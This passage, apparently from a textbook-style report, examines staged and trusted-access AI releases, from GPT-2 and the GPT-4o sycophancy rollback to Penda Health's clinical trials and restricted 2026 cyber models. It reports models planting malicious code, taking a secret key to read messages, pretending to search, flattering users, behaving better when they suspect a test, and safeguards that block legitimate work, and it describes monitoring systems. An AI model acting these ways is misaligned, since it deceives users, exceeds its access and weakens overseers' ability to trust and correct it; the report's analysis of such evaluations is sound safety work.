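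Outside testers look for failures that the developer did not think of. OpenAI planted tempting targets in a hacking test, and Astra attacked none of them. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulation in which someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra took malicious actions, such as planting harmful code, in 60 of 499 runs of this simulation. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Such results show that a failure can happen but not how often it will happen in deployment, because testers choose situations likely to produce it.

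Next, the developer may run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small random share of users and comparing them with the rest. This is often the first stage with a proper comparison group, and the first to show how ordinary users respond. The test is too small to reveal rare harms and usually too short to reveal harms that develop slowly.

General release is also a stage if the developer keeps measuring and can still reverse the release, which is not possible with a downloadable model. This stage has the largest sample, but no comparison group unless some users stay on the old version.

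### What 50,000 clean trials can prove

Suppose a system has completed 50,000 trials without a severe failure. If the trials are independent and each has a probability p of failing, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For large n, that value is almost exactly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

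| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 50,000 | 3 in 50,000 | 600 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 50,000 clean trials cannot distinguish zero from 600 failures a day.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that testers notice every failure. If they miss half of the failures, the limit doubles to 1,200 a day. If the 50,000 trials came from only 500 people, and failures depend mostly on who is using the system, the effective sample size is closer to 500. The trials would then rule out only problems that affect more than about 0.6% of people.

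A stage that exposes a new model to only a small share of use can miss rare harms. Suppose a developer with 10 million uses a day routes 1% of them to a new model for a week, or 700,000 uses in total. If one use in a million causes a severe failure, the developer has only about a 50% chance of seeing one that week. After general release, the model would cause about ten such failures a day. That rate may be tolerable if each failure is a wrong refund and the developer can reverse the release quickly, but not if each failure is a death.

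A trial on real users cannot safely rule out a harm that must not happen even once, because a trial large enough to do so would risk causing the harm. The developer has to rely on other evidence, such as tests of what the model can do and limits on what it can access. A trial without incidents is even weaker evidence of safety against attackers, who will search for a prompt that gets past the safeguards.

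The hospital's plan has a milder version of this problem. The hospital expects 20 faulty letters in 10,000 to reach patients, so 500 letters would contain about one. It would need to check nearly 12,000 letters in each group, more than it sends in a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the model had doubled the rate. It would do better to count all factual mistakes, including trivial ones, and to treat the trial as a test of accuracy rather than of harm.

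### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 was an early attempt at staging. In February 2019 the company published a small version with 124 million weights and held back the largest, with 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released versions with 355 million weights in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers. When a team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated text out of 10, the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. When OpenAI announced the final release, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

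The credibility scores were useful for the last decision because the largest version scored barely higher than one already in circulation. The evidence on misuse was much weaker, since OpenAI could not see what people did with downloaded copies. It also published no rule for which findings would stop the next release, and it could not take back a version once people had it. In August, two computer science graduates released their own model, about the same size as the one OpenAI was still withholding, so further delay would have protected people less.

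### GPT-4o's flattering update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the much fuller process the company had by April 2025. OpenAI put each update to a ChatGPT model through automated tests of abilities and behaviour, safety tests, conversations with expert testers and an A/B test. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also measured problems such as deception, but mainly to track its progress over time.

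An update to GPT-4o did well in automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named flattery as the problem, and no test measured it. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' unease.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. The new version of GPT‑4o flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The quick reversal limited the harm, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so a few days were enough to reach many of them.

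The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on the same signal as the training. OpenAI had added a reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, which trained the model to do well on the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI then used to help judge the result.

OpenAI had tested the changes in the update separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A developer therefore has to test the combination it intends to release, even if each change has passed its own tests.

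OpenAI can now block a launch over deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B test looks good. The company also added tests for flattery, planned an early trial for volunteers before some launches, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

The new process gives testers' unease more weight, but OpenAI did not specify how much. If a tester finds half of all harmless updates slightly off, letting any such comment block a launch would stop half of the harmless updates. A better rule might require staff to turn the comment into a test before the launch. In this case, they could have had the model respond to a few hundred people who were confidently wrong and counted how often it agreed with them.

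### Forecasting from replayed conversations

OpenAI has since developed replay into a method of forecasting, called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
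3. Use other models to search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and to count the known kinds.
4. Treat the rate of each kind as a forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, make the same count in real conversations and compare.

The last step is the most valuable, because it lets a developer find out how far to trust the method. For GPT-5.4, the researchers recorded forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They revised the forecasts after the model's release, but before they looked at the results from real use. These four show how much the accuracy varied:

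| Cases per 100,000 replies | Previous model, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Made-up facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast for it was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error among the 20 forecasts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a much smaller median error, a factor of 1.5, across the releases studied.

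The method did well at predicting the direction of large changes. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, predicted 7.

But the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that it would misbehave as often as the previous model. They beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed most, but a developer cannot know beforehand which behaviours those will be, only which forecasts differ from the old rates. Eight of the 20 forecasts differed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction for five of those eight. A forecast of a large change is therefore a good reason to investigate, but not enough by itself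 to justify a release or a delay.

Much of the error arose because the replays did not run on quite the same software as the live product. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect match, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed a mismatch that they suspect was mainly responsible.

Sample size is a harder limit. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

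An agent's work is harder to replay because the agent uses tools, and a new model acting on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For Astra, OpenAI had a second model imitate the tools' responses, and this model could run code in a copy of the original files. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's. In one replay of an employee's request to investigate duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read workplace messages.

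Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap between 34 and 73, so the comparison is good evidence that Astra misbehaves less than Sol on such tasks. It is weaker evidence about how often Astra will misbehave for customers, whose work differs from that of OpenAI's staff. The published comparisons with real use cover earlier models, so they do not establish how accurate the Astra forecast was. The monitor also has a higher severity level, for actions that are part of a broader plan to misbehave, and neither model reached it. By the rule of three, that result rules out only rates above about 1 in 18,000 tasks.

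### Models that can tell they are being tested

A test is less useful if the model recognises it and behaves better than usual. Replay was meant partly to solve this problem, and for GPT-5.2 it largely did. When prompted to classify conversations as real or test, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays as tests. It correctly labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests, often because they looked like exam questions.

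The results for Astra are less reassuring. Its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work by several models. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so suspicion that the models expressed in writing does not explain Astra's better record. But a model can suspect a test without writing that it does, and Astra is better than Sol at controlling what its reasoning reveals.

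Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, found signs of suspicion in 41% to 51% of its Astra runs, depending on how long the model reasoned. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

This supports staging, because a small release to real users contains no artificial clues for a model to detect. If a model misbehaves more often there than in the replays, the difference is a warning. Staging could miss a model that misbehaves only when it has a rare and valuable opportunity, since the model might pass through every stage before one arose.

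### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

Deployers can run experiments too, and they can measure things that a developer can't see. Penda Health runs a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during a visit. A green light means no concern, and a yellow one offers optional advice. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can ignore the advice.

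*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Penda gave the assistant to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the assistant rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

In the main part of the study, clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant. The assistant slowed down badly when many clinicians used it at once, a problem Penda had not seen in earlier testing and had to fix. Clinicians were also ignoring good advice. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts.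 After Penda coached the clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues, the share fell to 20% among those who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

The study therefore measured the assistant together with a management campaign, and a clinic that installed only the software should expect smaller reductions in errors. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* suggests that the reductions may also be inflated, because baseline error rates were unusually high and the measure of diagnostic errors was not standard. The published figures imply that reviewers found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the assistant. The reviewers judged visits from written notes, and the assistant encouraged clinicians to write longer notes, so part of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

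A second trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, measured patient outcomes. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, and again assigned clinicians at random. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

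Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the assistant and for 2.0% of other patients. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the assistant cut the odds of failure by 23%, but the data were compatible with anything from a 45% cut to an 8% increase. Clinicians with the assistant again wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

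The two results are compatible. The assistant probably improves what clinicians record and decide, but nobody has shown that patients recover better as a result. Most patients at such clinics get well anyway, which leaves little room for improvement. The second trial also had no campaign to make clinicians use the assistant. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

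Penda's experience with an earlier version of the assistant shows why the definition of a failure matters as much as the number of trials. Penda's staff reviewed 99 of that version's outputs and rated none unsafe, which by the rule of three is consistent with a rate of up to 3%. In an outside evaluation, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 records from mid-2024 and found actively harmful advice in 7.8%. If that were the true rate, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. The difference is more likely due to the two groups of reviewers having different ideas of what counts as unsafe than to chance.

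### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a system runs on real cases and records output that nobody acts on. A hospital could have a model suggest doses for two months while doctors prescribe as usual, then compare the suggestions with what the pharmacist approved. Patients face no risk from the model's mistakes, and the hospital learns how often the model is wrong on the hospital's own cases, including the abbreviations its staff use.

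A silent trial can't show how people will respond to the output. If Penda had run its assistant only silently, it would have learned that the red alerts were mostly sound, but not that clinicians would ignore them until someone coached them. A hospital should therefore follow a silent trial with a small live one.

Penda ran its assistant silently for the clinicians in the comparison group to see which alerts they would have received. One of their patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. The assistant had produced several red alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. Korom and colleagues judged that the death might have been preventable if the clinician had seen and followed the alerts. An infant in the group with the assistant also died, early in the trial, when the red alerts did not always appear on the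 screen.

The first of these deaths is a serious objection to long silent trials. Hiding a system's warnings is reasonable when nobody knows whether they are accurate, because false alarms also harm patients. It becomes harder to defend as evidence grows that the warnings are accurate. A hospital could have a doctor review the most serious hidden alerts within minutes and step in when necessary. This would weaken the comparison between the groups, but the hospital could still count how often the doctor stepped in.

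### People and harms that a trial misses

People who take part in early stages often differ from those who come later. In the study of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues left out business customers, conversations with attached files and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the forecasts may not hold for them. The study also provides some evidence of how much such differences matter. Forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were still useful but less accurate, with an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations.

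The mismatch matters more for small groups. If 1% of 50,000 clean trials were in Swahili, the developer has only 500 trials in that language, and by the rule of three the failure rate in Swahili could be as high as 0.6%. A developer that expects many Swahili speakers should recruit more of them for testing, or release the model to them later.

A trial that ends in weeks can miss slow harms. Flattery became obvious in days, but emotional dependence on a chatbot or the loss of a clinician's skills might take months or years to appear. A developer could keep a random 1% of users on the old version for a year and compare them with everyone else. This would measure some effects on the users themselves, if the old version remained safe and people did not switch to a rival.

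Staged deployment is a good way to find faults in a product, but it measures effects on a labour market poorly because those effects spread to people without access. A copywriter can lose work because clients use a new model, whether or not the copywriter has access to it, so comparing people with and without access would miss the loss. One clinician at Penda noticed a small spillover, saying that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". To measure wider effects, a developer would have to release a model in some regions before others, and even that comparison could miss some of them because work moves easily across borders.

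### Consent to being part of the experiment

The two Penda studies handled consent differently. In the first, patients had signed the clinics' general consent form, which allows research on records without names. An ethics committee decided that they did not need to consent to the study itself, because their care was the same as in an ordinary phased rollout. In the second, researchers told patients that an AI tool would assist clinicians and asked for written consent. Of the 10,913 eligible patients, 322 (about 3%) refused. An independent board also reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

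Technology companies usually rely on their terms of use for consent when they run A/B tests, and few people read those terms. The companies' best defence is that they could have given the new version to everyone without asking, so when they give it to a random few, fewer people are exposed and the company learns more. This argument is strong for small changes, such as shorter answers, but weaker when the company already suspects a problem, as some of OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o, because users are then helping to test for a danger they haven't heard about.

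Asking for consent can make a trial less informative. People who volunteer for an early version are likely to be enthusiasts, and a trial of them might have missed how GPT-4o affected someone in distress. The second Penda trial avoided most of this problem by asking every eligible patient in person, which a company with hundreds of millions of users can't do. Such a company could still show a notice to users it selects at random and let them decline. If few declined, the sample would remain close to representative.

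How developers ask for consent should depend on what could go wrong. A general notice is enough for a change in tone, but people should have a clear chance to refuse a version that might affect their health or money. Users cannot consent for others, so if an experimental agent might delete a colleague's files, the developer has to protect that colleague by limiting what the agent can access.

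## Restricting access by trust: the limited releases of 2026

Staged deployment, in which people get a system at different times, helps when a developer is unsure what the system will do, because each stage can settle some of the doubt. It helps less with an ability that the developer already knows to be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as breaking into well-defended computers. Developers restrict such abilities to vetted users, an approach called trusted access. A developer can combine the two approaches by giving an ability to ten approved companies, then to a thousand, and never to the public.

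The idea grew out of research on how to release models. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access:

| Level | What people outside the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing |
| Gradual or staged | Use versions that the developer releases over time, as with GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use the model on the developer's own site or app |
| Cloud-based or API | Connect their own software to the model |
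| Downloadable | Copy the weights and run them |
| Fully open | Copy the weights and study how the developer made them |

A developer gives up control over misuse by moving down the table and keeps more power by moving up. Solaiman's levels describe a release as a whole, but trusted access lets one model occupy several levels at once. A developer can block the public from using a model to write attack code while allowing an approved bank to do so through an API. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits Shevlane with the related idea of structured access, in which a developer offers a model's abilities through an interface it controls, so that it can enforce rules, monitor use and withdraw access.

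The developer first checks who applicants are, what they want the ability for, and whether they can protect it. Their security matters because an attacker who breaks into an approved account gets the same access as its owner.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, customers of its restricted models must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Security teams have good reason to dislike this, since their conversations may describe unpatched flaws in their own software. Anthropic plans to let them store the records on their own systems and to run automated monitoring there. Until that is ready, some approved security customers who already had an exemption from data retention can keep it, so Anthropic may hold the fewest records on some of the people with access to the most dangerous capabilities.

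Finally, the developer can revoke access only to a hosted model, and a user who loses access still knows about the flaws the model has already found.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had reached five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic based the restriction on these results and did not say that the model had crossed a capability threshold. The July version of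 its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cybersecurity.

Project Glasswing gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it for defence and, as far as they could, share what they learned. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

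Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that making a system available does not by itself give people access, because they also need the resources and skill to use it. A volunteer with Anthropic's approval but no budget could have done little at those prices. Mythos 5.2, released in November, costs 68% less.

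In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and health care. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before gaining access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners whose software is so widely used is sensible, because repairing it protects many people who will never have access to the model. But Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools, and it had reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

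### The government's part in June

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June, the day of that expansion. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. A developer could ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency would decide with the help of classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and choose those partners together with officials.

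The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or permit. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had rejected in May, hours before he was due to sign it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thinks the sentence about licences responds to a worry that review would become approval in practice. It also expects developers to face growing pressure to take part.

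Ten days later the government used a different power to issue the export order described earlier. Anthropic had just begun to offer Fable 5 to everyone, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. The order barred foreign nationals from both models, so access depended on nationality instead of vetting. It shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the company knew well, but not Americans it knew little about. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need a way to check their users' nationality.

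Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described the evidence only orally. It also argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to every developer. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent process. This is Anthropic's account, and officials may have known things they did not tell the company.

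After the government lifted the controls and gave its approval, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for what it called "a set of US organizations". It is unclear from this wording whether officials approved the list of customers or only the model's return. In either case, Anthropic was waiting for permission to serve its customers by the end of the month, although an order at the start of the month had disclaimed compulsory permits.

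### Astra

OpenAI was running a similar programme called Daybreak. The company rated its model GPT-5.6 Sol at the High threshold for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported on 11 August that OpenAI had added a specialised version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for approved users only, and had divided Daybreak into Blue and Red tiers. Blue and Red are the security industry's terms for defenders and authorised attackers.

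By then OpenAI had a more difficult case in Astra, a model it had suspected since 7 August of reaching Critical ability, which roughly means being able to break into many well-defended systems unaided. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company voluntarily told the White House it would delay the release. OpenAI also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

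On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, training that rewards good results, on its latest models for two weeks. The pause followed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

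OpenAI used the time partly to extend its monitoring. Detectors that need little computing power now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm of the most serious kind is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Anthropic's latest filters against weapons requests, described earlier, add only about 1%, but they check conversations rather than long chains of actions. The 20% figure gives developers a strong reason to reserve such monitoring for their most dangerous models. OpenAI requires it when models at least as capable as Sol use tools in training or tests.

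OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning and two days after announcing that the model had reached the Critical threshold. It planned to give access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and then to members of Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, it relied on safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. The company expected the safeguards to be more restrictive than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they would sometimes block legitimate work, including defensive work and long tasks unrelated to security.

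Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, but OpenAI sold Astra to everyone and withheld only one of its abilities. OpenAI's approach gives people far more of the benefit, but it also lets attackers open an ordinary account and look for a jailbreak, whereas an outsider who wanted Mythos Preview's abilities had to get into a partner's account.

### From chosen partners to applications

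Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program on 6 October. The program now has three tiers, and security teams apply for the one that fits their work. The Glasswing partners moved into a tier called Specialized Access. Approved teams can also have Anthropic loosen the filters on models it sells to the public, such as Opus 5.5.

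OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that a small number of approved customers would get it first, because of concern that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Staying in scope matters even when customers are vetted, since an honest customer's agent can still get into someone else's computers.

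The same month, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to vetted users and its safeguarded counterpart, Fable 5.2, to everyone. By the end of the year, both companies had settled on much the same arrangement, with a guarded product for the public and a less guarded one for vetted users.

### The argument for a head start

The case for these releases has three premises:

1. Defenders gain more from a head start than attackers do.
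2. Vetting can separate defenders from attackers.
3. The head start lasts long enough for defenders to repair the flaws they find.

If all three are true, a restricted release makes the public safer than a general one. It is also better than no release if other companies will soon have the same ability. Anthropic predicted in June that many companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

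Defenders can be expected to gain more than attackers because repairs last. Once a program's maintainers have fixed a flaw and its users have installed the fix, no attacker can use that flaw, whatever model they have.

How much defenders gain from early access depends on where the flaws are. Suppose a model can find 100 flaws, and defenders fix 80 before attackers get the same model. If each flaw is in a different program, 80 programs are safe from attackers using the model. If all 100 are in one program, attackers can still break into it through the remaining 20. Fixes can also help attackers for a while, because anyone can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw, and attack people who have not updated.

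The evidence from large companies is encouraging. Anthropic reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security firm, had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. But some of the flaws matter less than Anthropic's first reports suggested. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's severity ratings with those of the software's maintainers for the same flaws. Claude put 91.5% of them in the two most serious classes, while the maintainers put 51.3% there.

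Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that attackers are known to have used only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and treats this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That may be true, but a successful head start for defenders would also result in very few attacks, so the figure doesn't help much in choosing between the two explanations.

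### Whether vetting can tell users apart

Vetting is easiest when users are few and well known. Suppose each of 200 approved organisations gives the model to 20 employees, and each year one employee in 10,000 turns dishonest or loses control of an account. The programme would then have about one bad account every two and a half years. If it grew to 200,000 organisations, it would have 400 a year.

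Growth therefore weakens the second premise, but most defenders can benefit directly only if the programme grows. A large programme must rely less on the initial check and more on logs and quick revocation, so Anthropic's exemptions from data retention become harder to justify as membership rises. Tiers help somewhat, because the developer can keep the strongest abilities for a small group and give other members a model that is still useful for routine defence.

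Some users are both defenders and attackers. The NSA protects American government systems and breaks into foreign ones. If an agency like that has a model for up to 30 days before anyone else, it may find a flaw in a widely used program and prefer to keep it for its own operations rather than report it. Verifying the agency's identity would not solve this. The government would need a rule about which flaws it must disclose, and the order's section on early access contains none.

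### Whether there is time to repair the flaws

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's analysis of the ledger as it stood on 2 November, about seven months into the programme:

| Entries in the ledger | Number |
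|---|---|
| Duplicates and withdrawn findings | 2,073 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported, but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Total | 7,349 |

By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. On the dashboard that accompanies the ledger, Anthropic (2026) reports that maintainers had fixed 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%, by the same date. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the larger number includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report, while VulnCheck counted only ledger entries with the status "fixed".

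The larger number is probably closer to the truth. Between VulnCheck's reviews in September and November, the number of fixes in the ledger rose only from 202 to 217, while the dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629. The ledger seems to lag behind the actual fixes. Even so, nearly nine in ten reported flaws had no released fix.

The pace of fixes is a bigger problem than the total. On 22 May, the dashboard showed 97 fixes for 1,596 reports (Openwall, 2026). Between then and November, maintainers released about 23 fixes a week while reports grew by about 150 a week. At that rate, maintainers would have fixed about a quarter of the 5,087 flaws by June 2027 if Anthropic reported nothing more. June 2027 is the later end of Anthropic's forecast for when rivals would catch up.

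Cornelißen points out that the ledger omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own software. These figures therefore leave out the part of the programme that has probably gone best. The backlog also includes reports that need no repair. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without an outside check, and says they may contain false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used data transfer tool, found that 19 of 34 reports described no vulnerability. Six described real but minor ones, and nine were still undecided.

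By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376. Attackers with an equally good model would not have to wait for the remaining reviews, and would need only a few of the candidates to be real.

VulnCheck argues that other people will find the same flaws while they wait, and cites the jump in duplicates as evidence. That evidence is weak, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says many of the duplicates repeated Anthropic's own findings. Garrity's September review offers better evidence: 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. This suggests that attackers could also find such flaws independently and exploit them.

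A head start also ends when the public gets a model with the same underlying skill, unless that model's safeguards work. With its safeguards removed, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on one of Anthropic's hacking tests, compared with 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Keeping this ability from attackers now depends on Opus 5.5's safeguards as well as on the list of approved users.

The third premise is therefore false for open-source software if it means that defenders will repair most of what they find in time. The argument can still hold with a weaker premise, that defenders repair more than they would have if everyone had got the model at once. Several hundred early fixes in widely used programs support this, along with whatever the partners fixed privately.

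Those fixes have to be weighed against the repairs that excluded defenders would have made. In shared open-source projects, these may be few, because the projects lack people to check and repair flaws, and thousands more people sending reports would mostly lengthen the queue. An organisation that would scan its own software and fix what it found adds to nobody else's work, so restricting access reduces protection most when it excludes organisations like that.

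Anthropic said in June that checking and patching flaws had become the bottleneck, but its original funding mostly paid for use of the model. It offered up to $100 million in credits, which partners can use to write patches as well as to find flaws, and donated $4 million to open-source groups. The executive order also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, which is closer to what maintainers lack.

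### Defenders left outside

Critics of trusted access make a strong case on behalf of small organisations. A rural hospital that wrote its own scheduling software benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but no Glasswing partner has any reason to examine the scheduling software. An attacker with a rival developer's model might examine it. The hospital could ask a public model for help, but it may meet the same refusals as the student defenders described earlier.

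Developers reply that the restrictions are temporary and that they are widening access as fast as they safely can. Their record partly supports this. Anthropic expanded access from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months, then opened applications. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion in credits. The executive order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. But a hospital with no security staff has nobody to fill in the application or act on the results, even if it receives credits. It would gain more from a shared team that scanned and repaired software for fifty such hospitals.

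Developers also say they cannot yet make these abilities safe for everyone. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release. By 12 June Fable 5 was on general sale, with safeguards that Anthropic, the government and outside testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break. Either the safeguards improved very quickly or the company changed its mind about how strong they needed to be. Outsiders have no good way to tell which happened, and that is a reason to ask developers to publish their standard for lifting a restriction.

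### Power over the list

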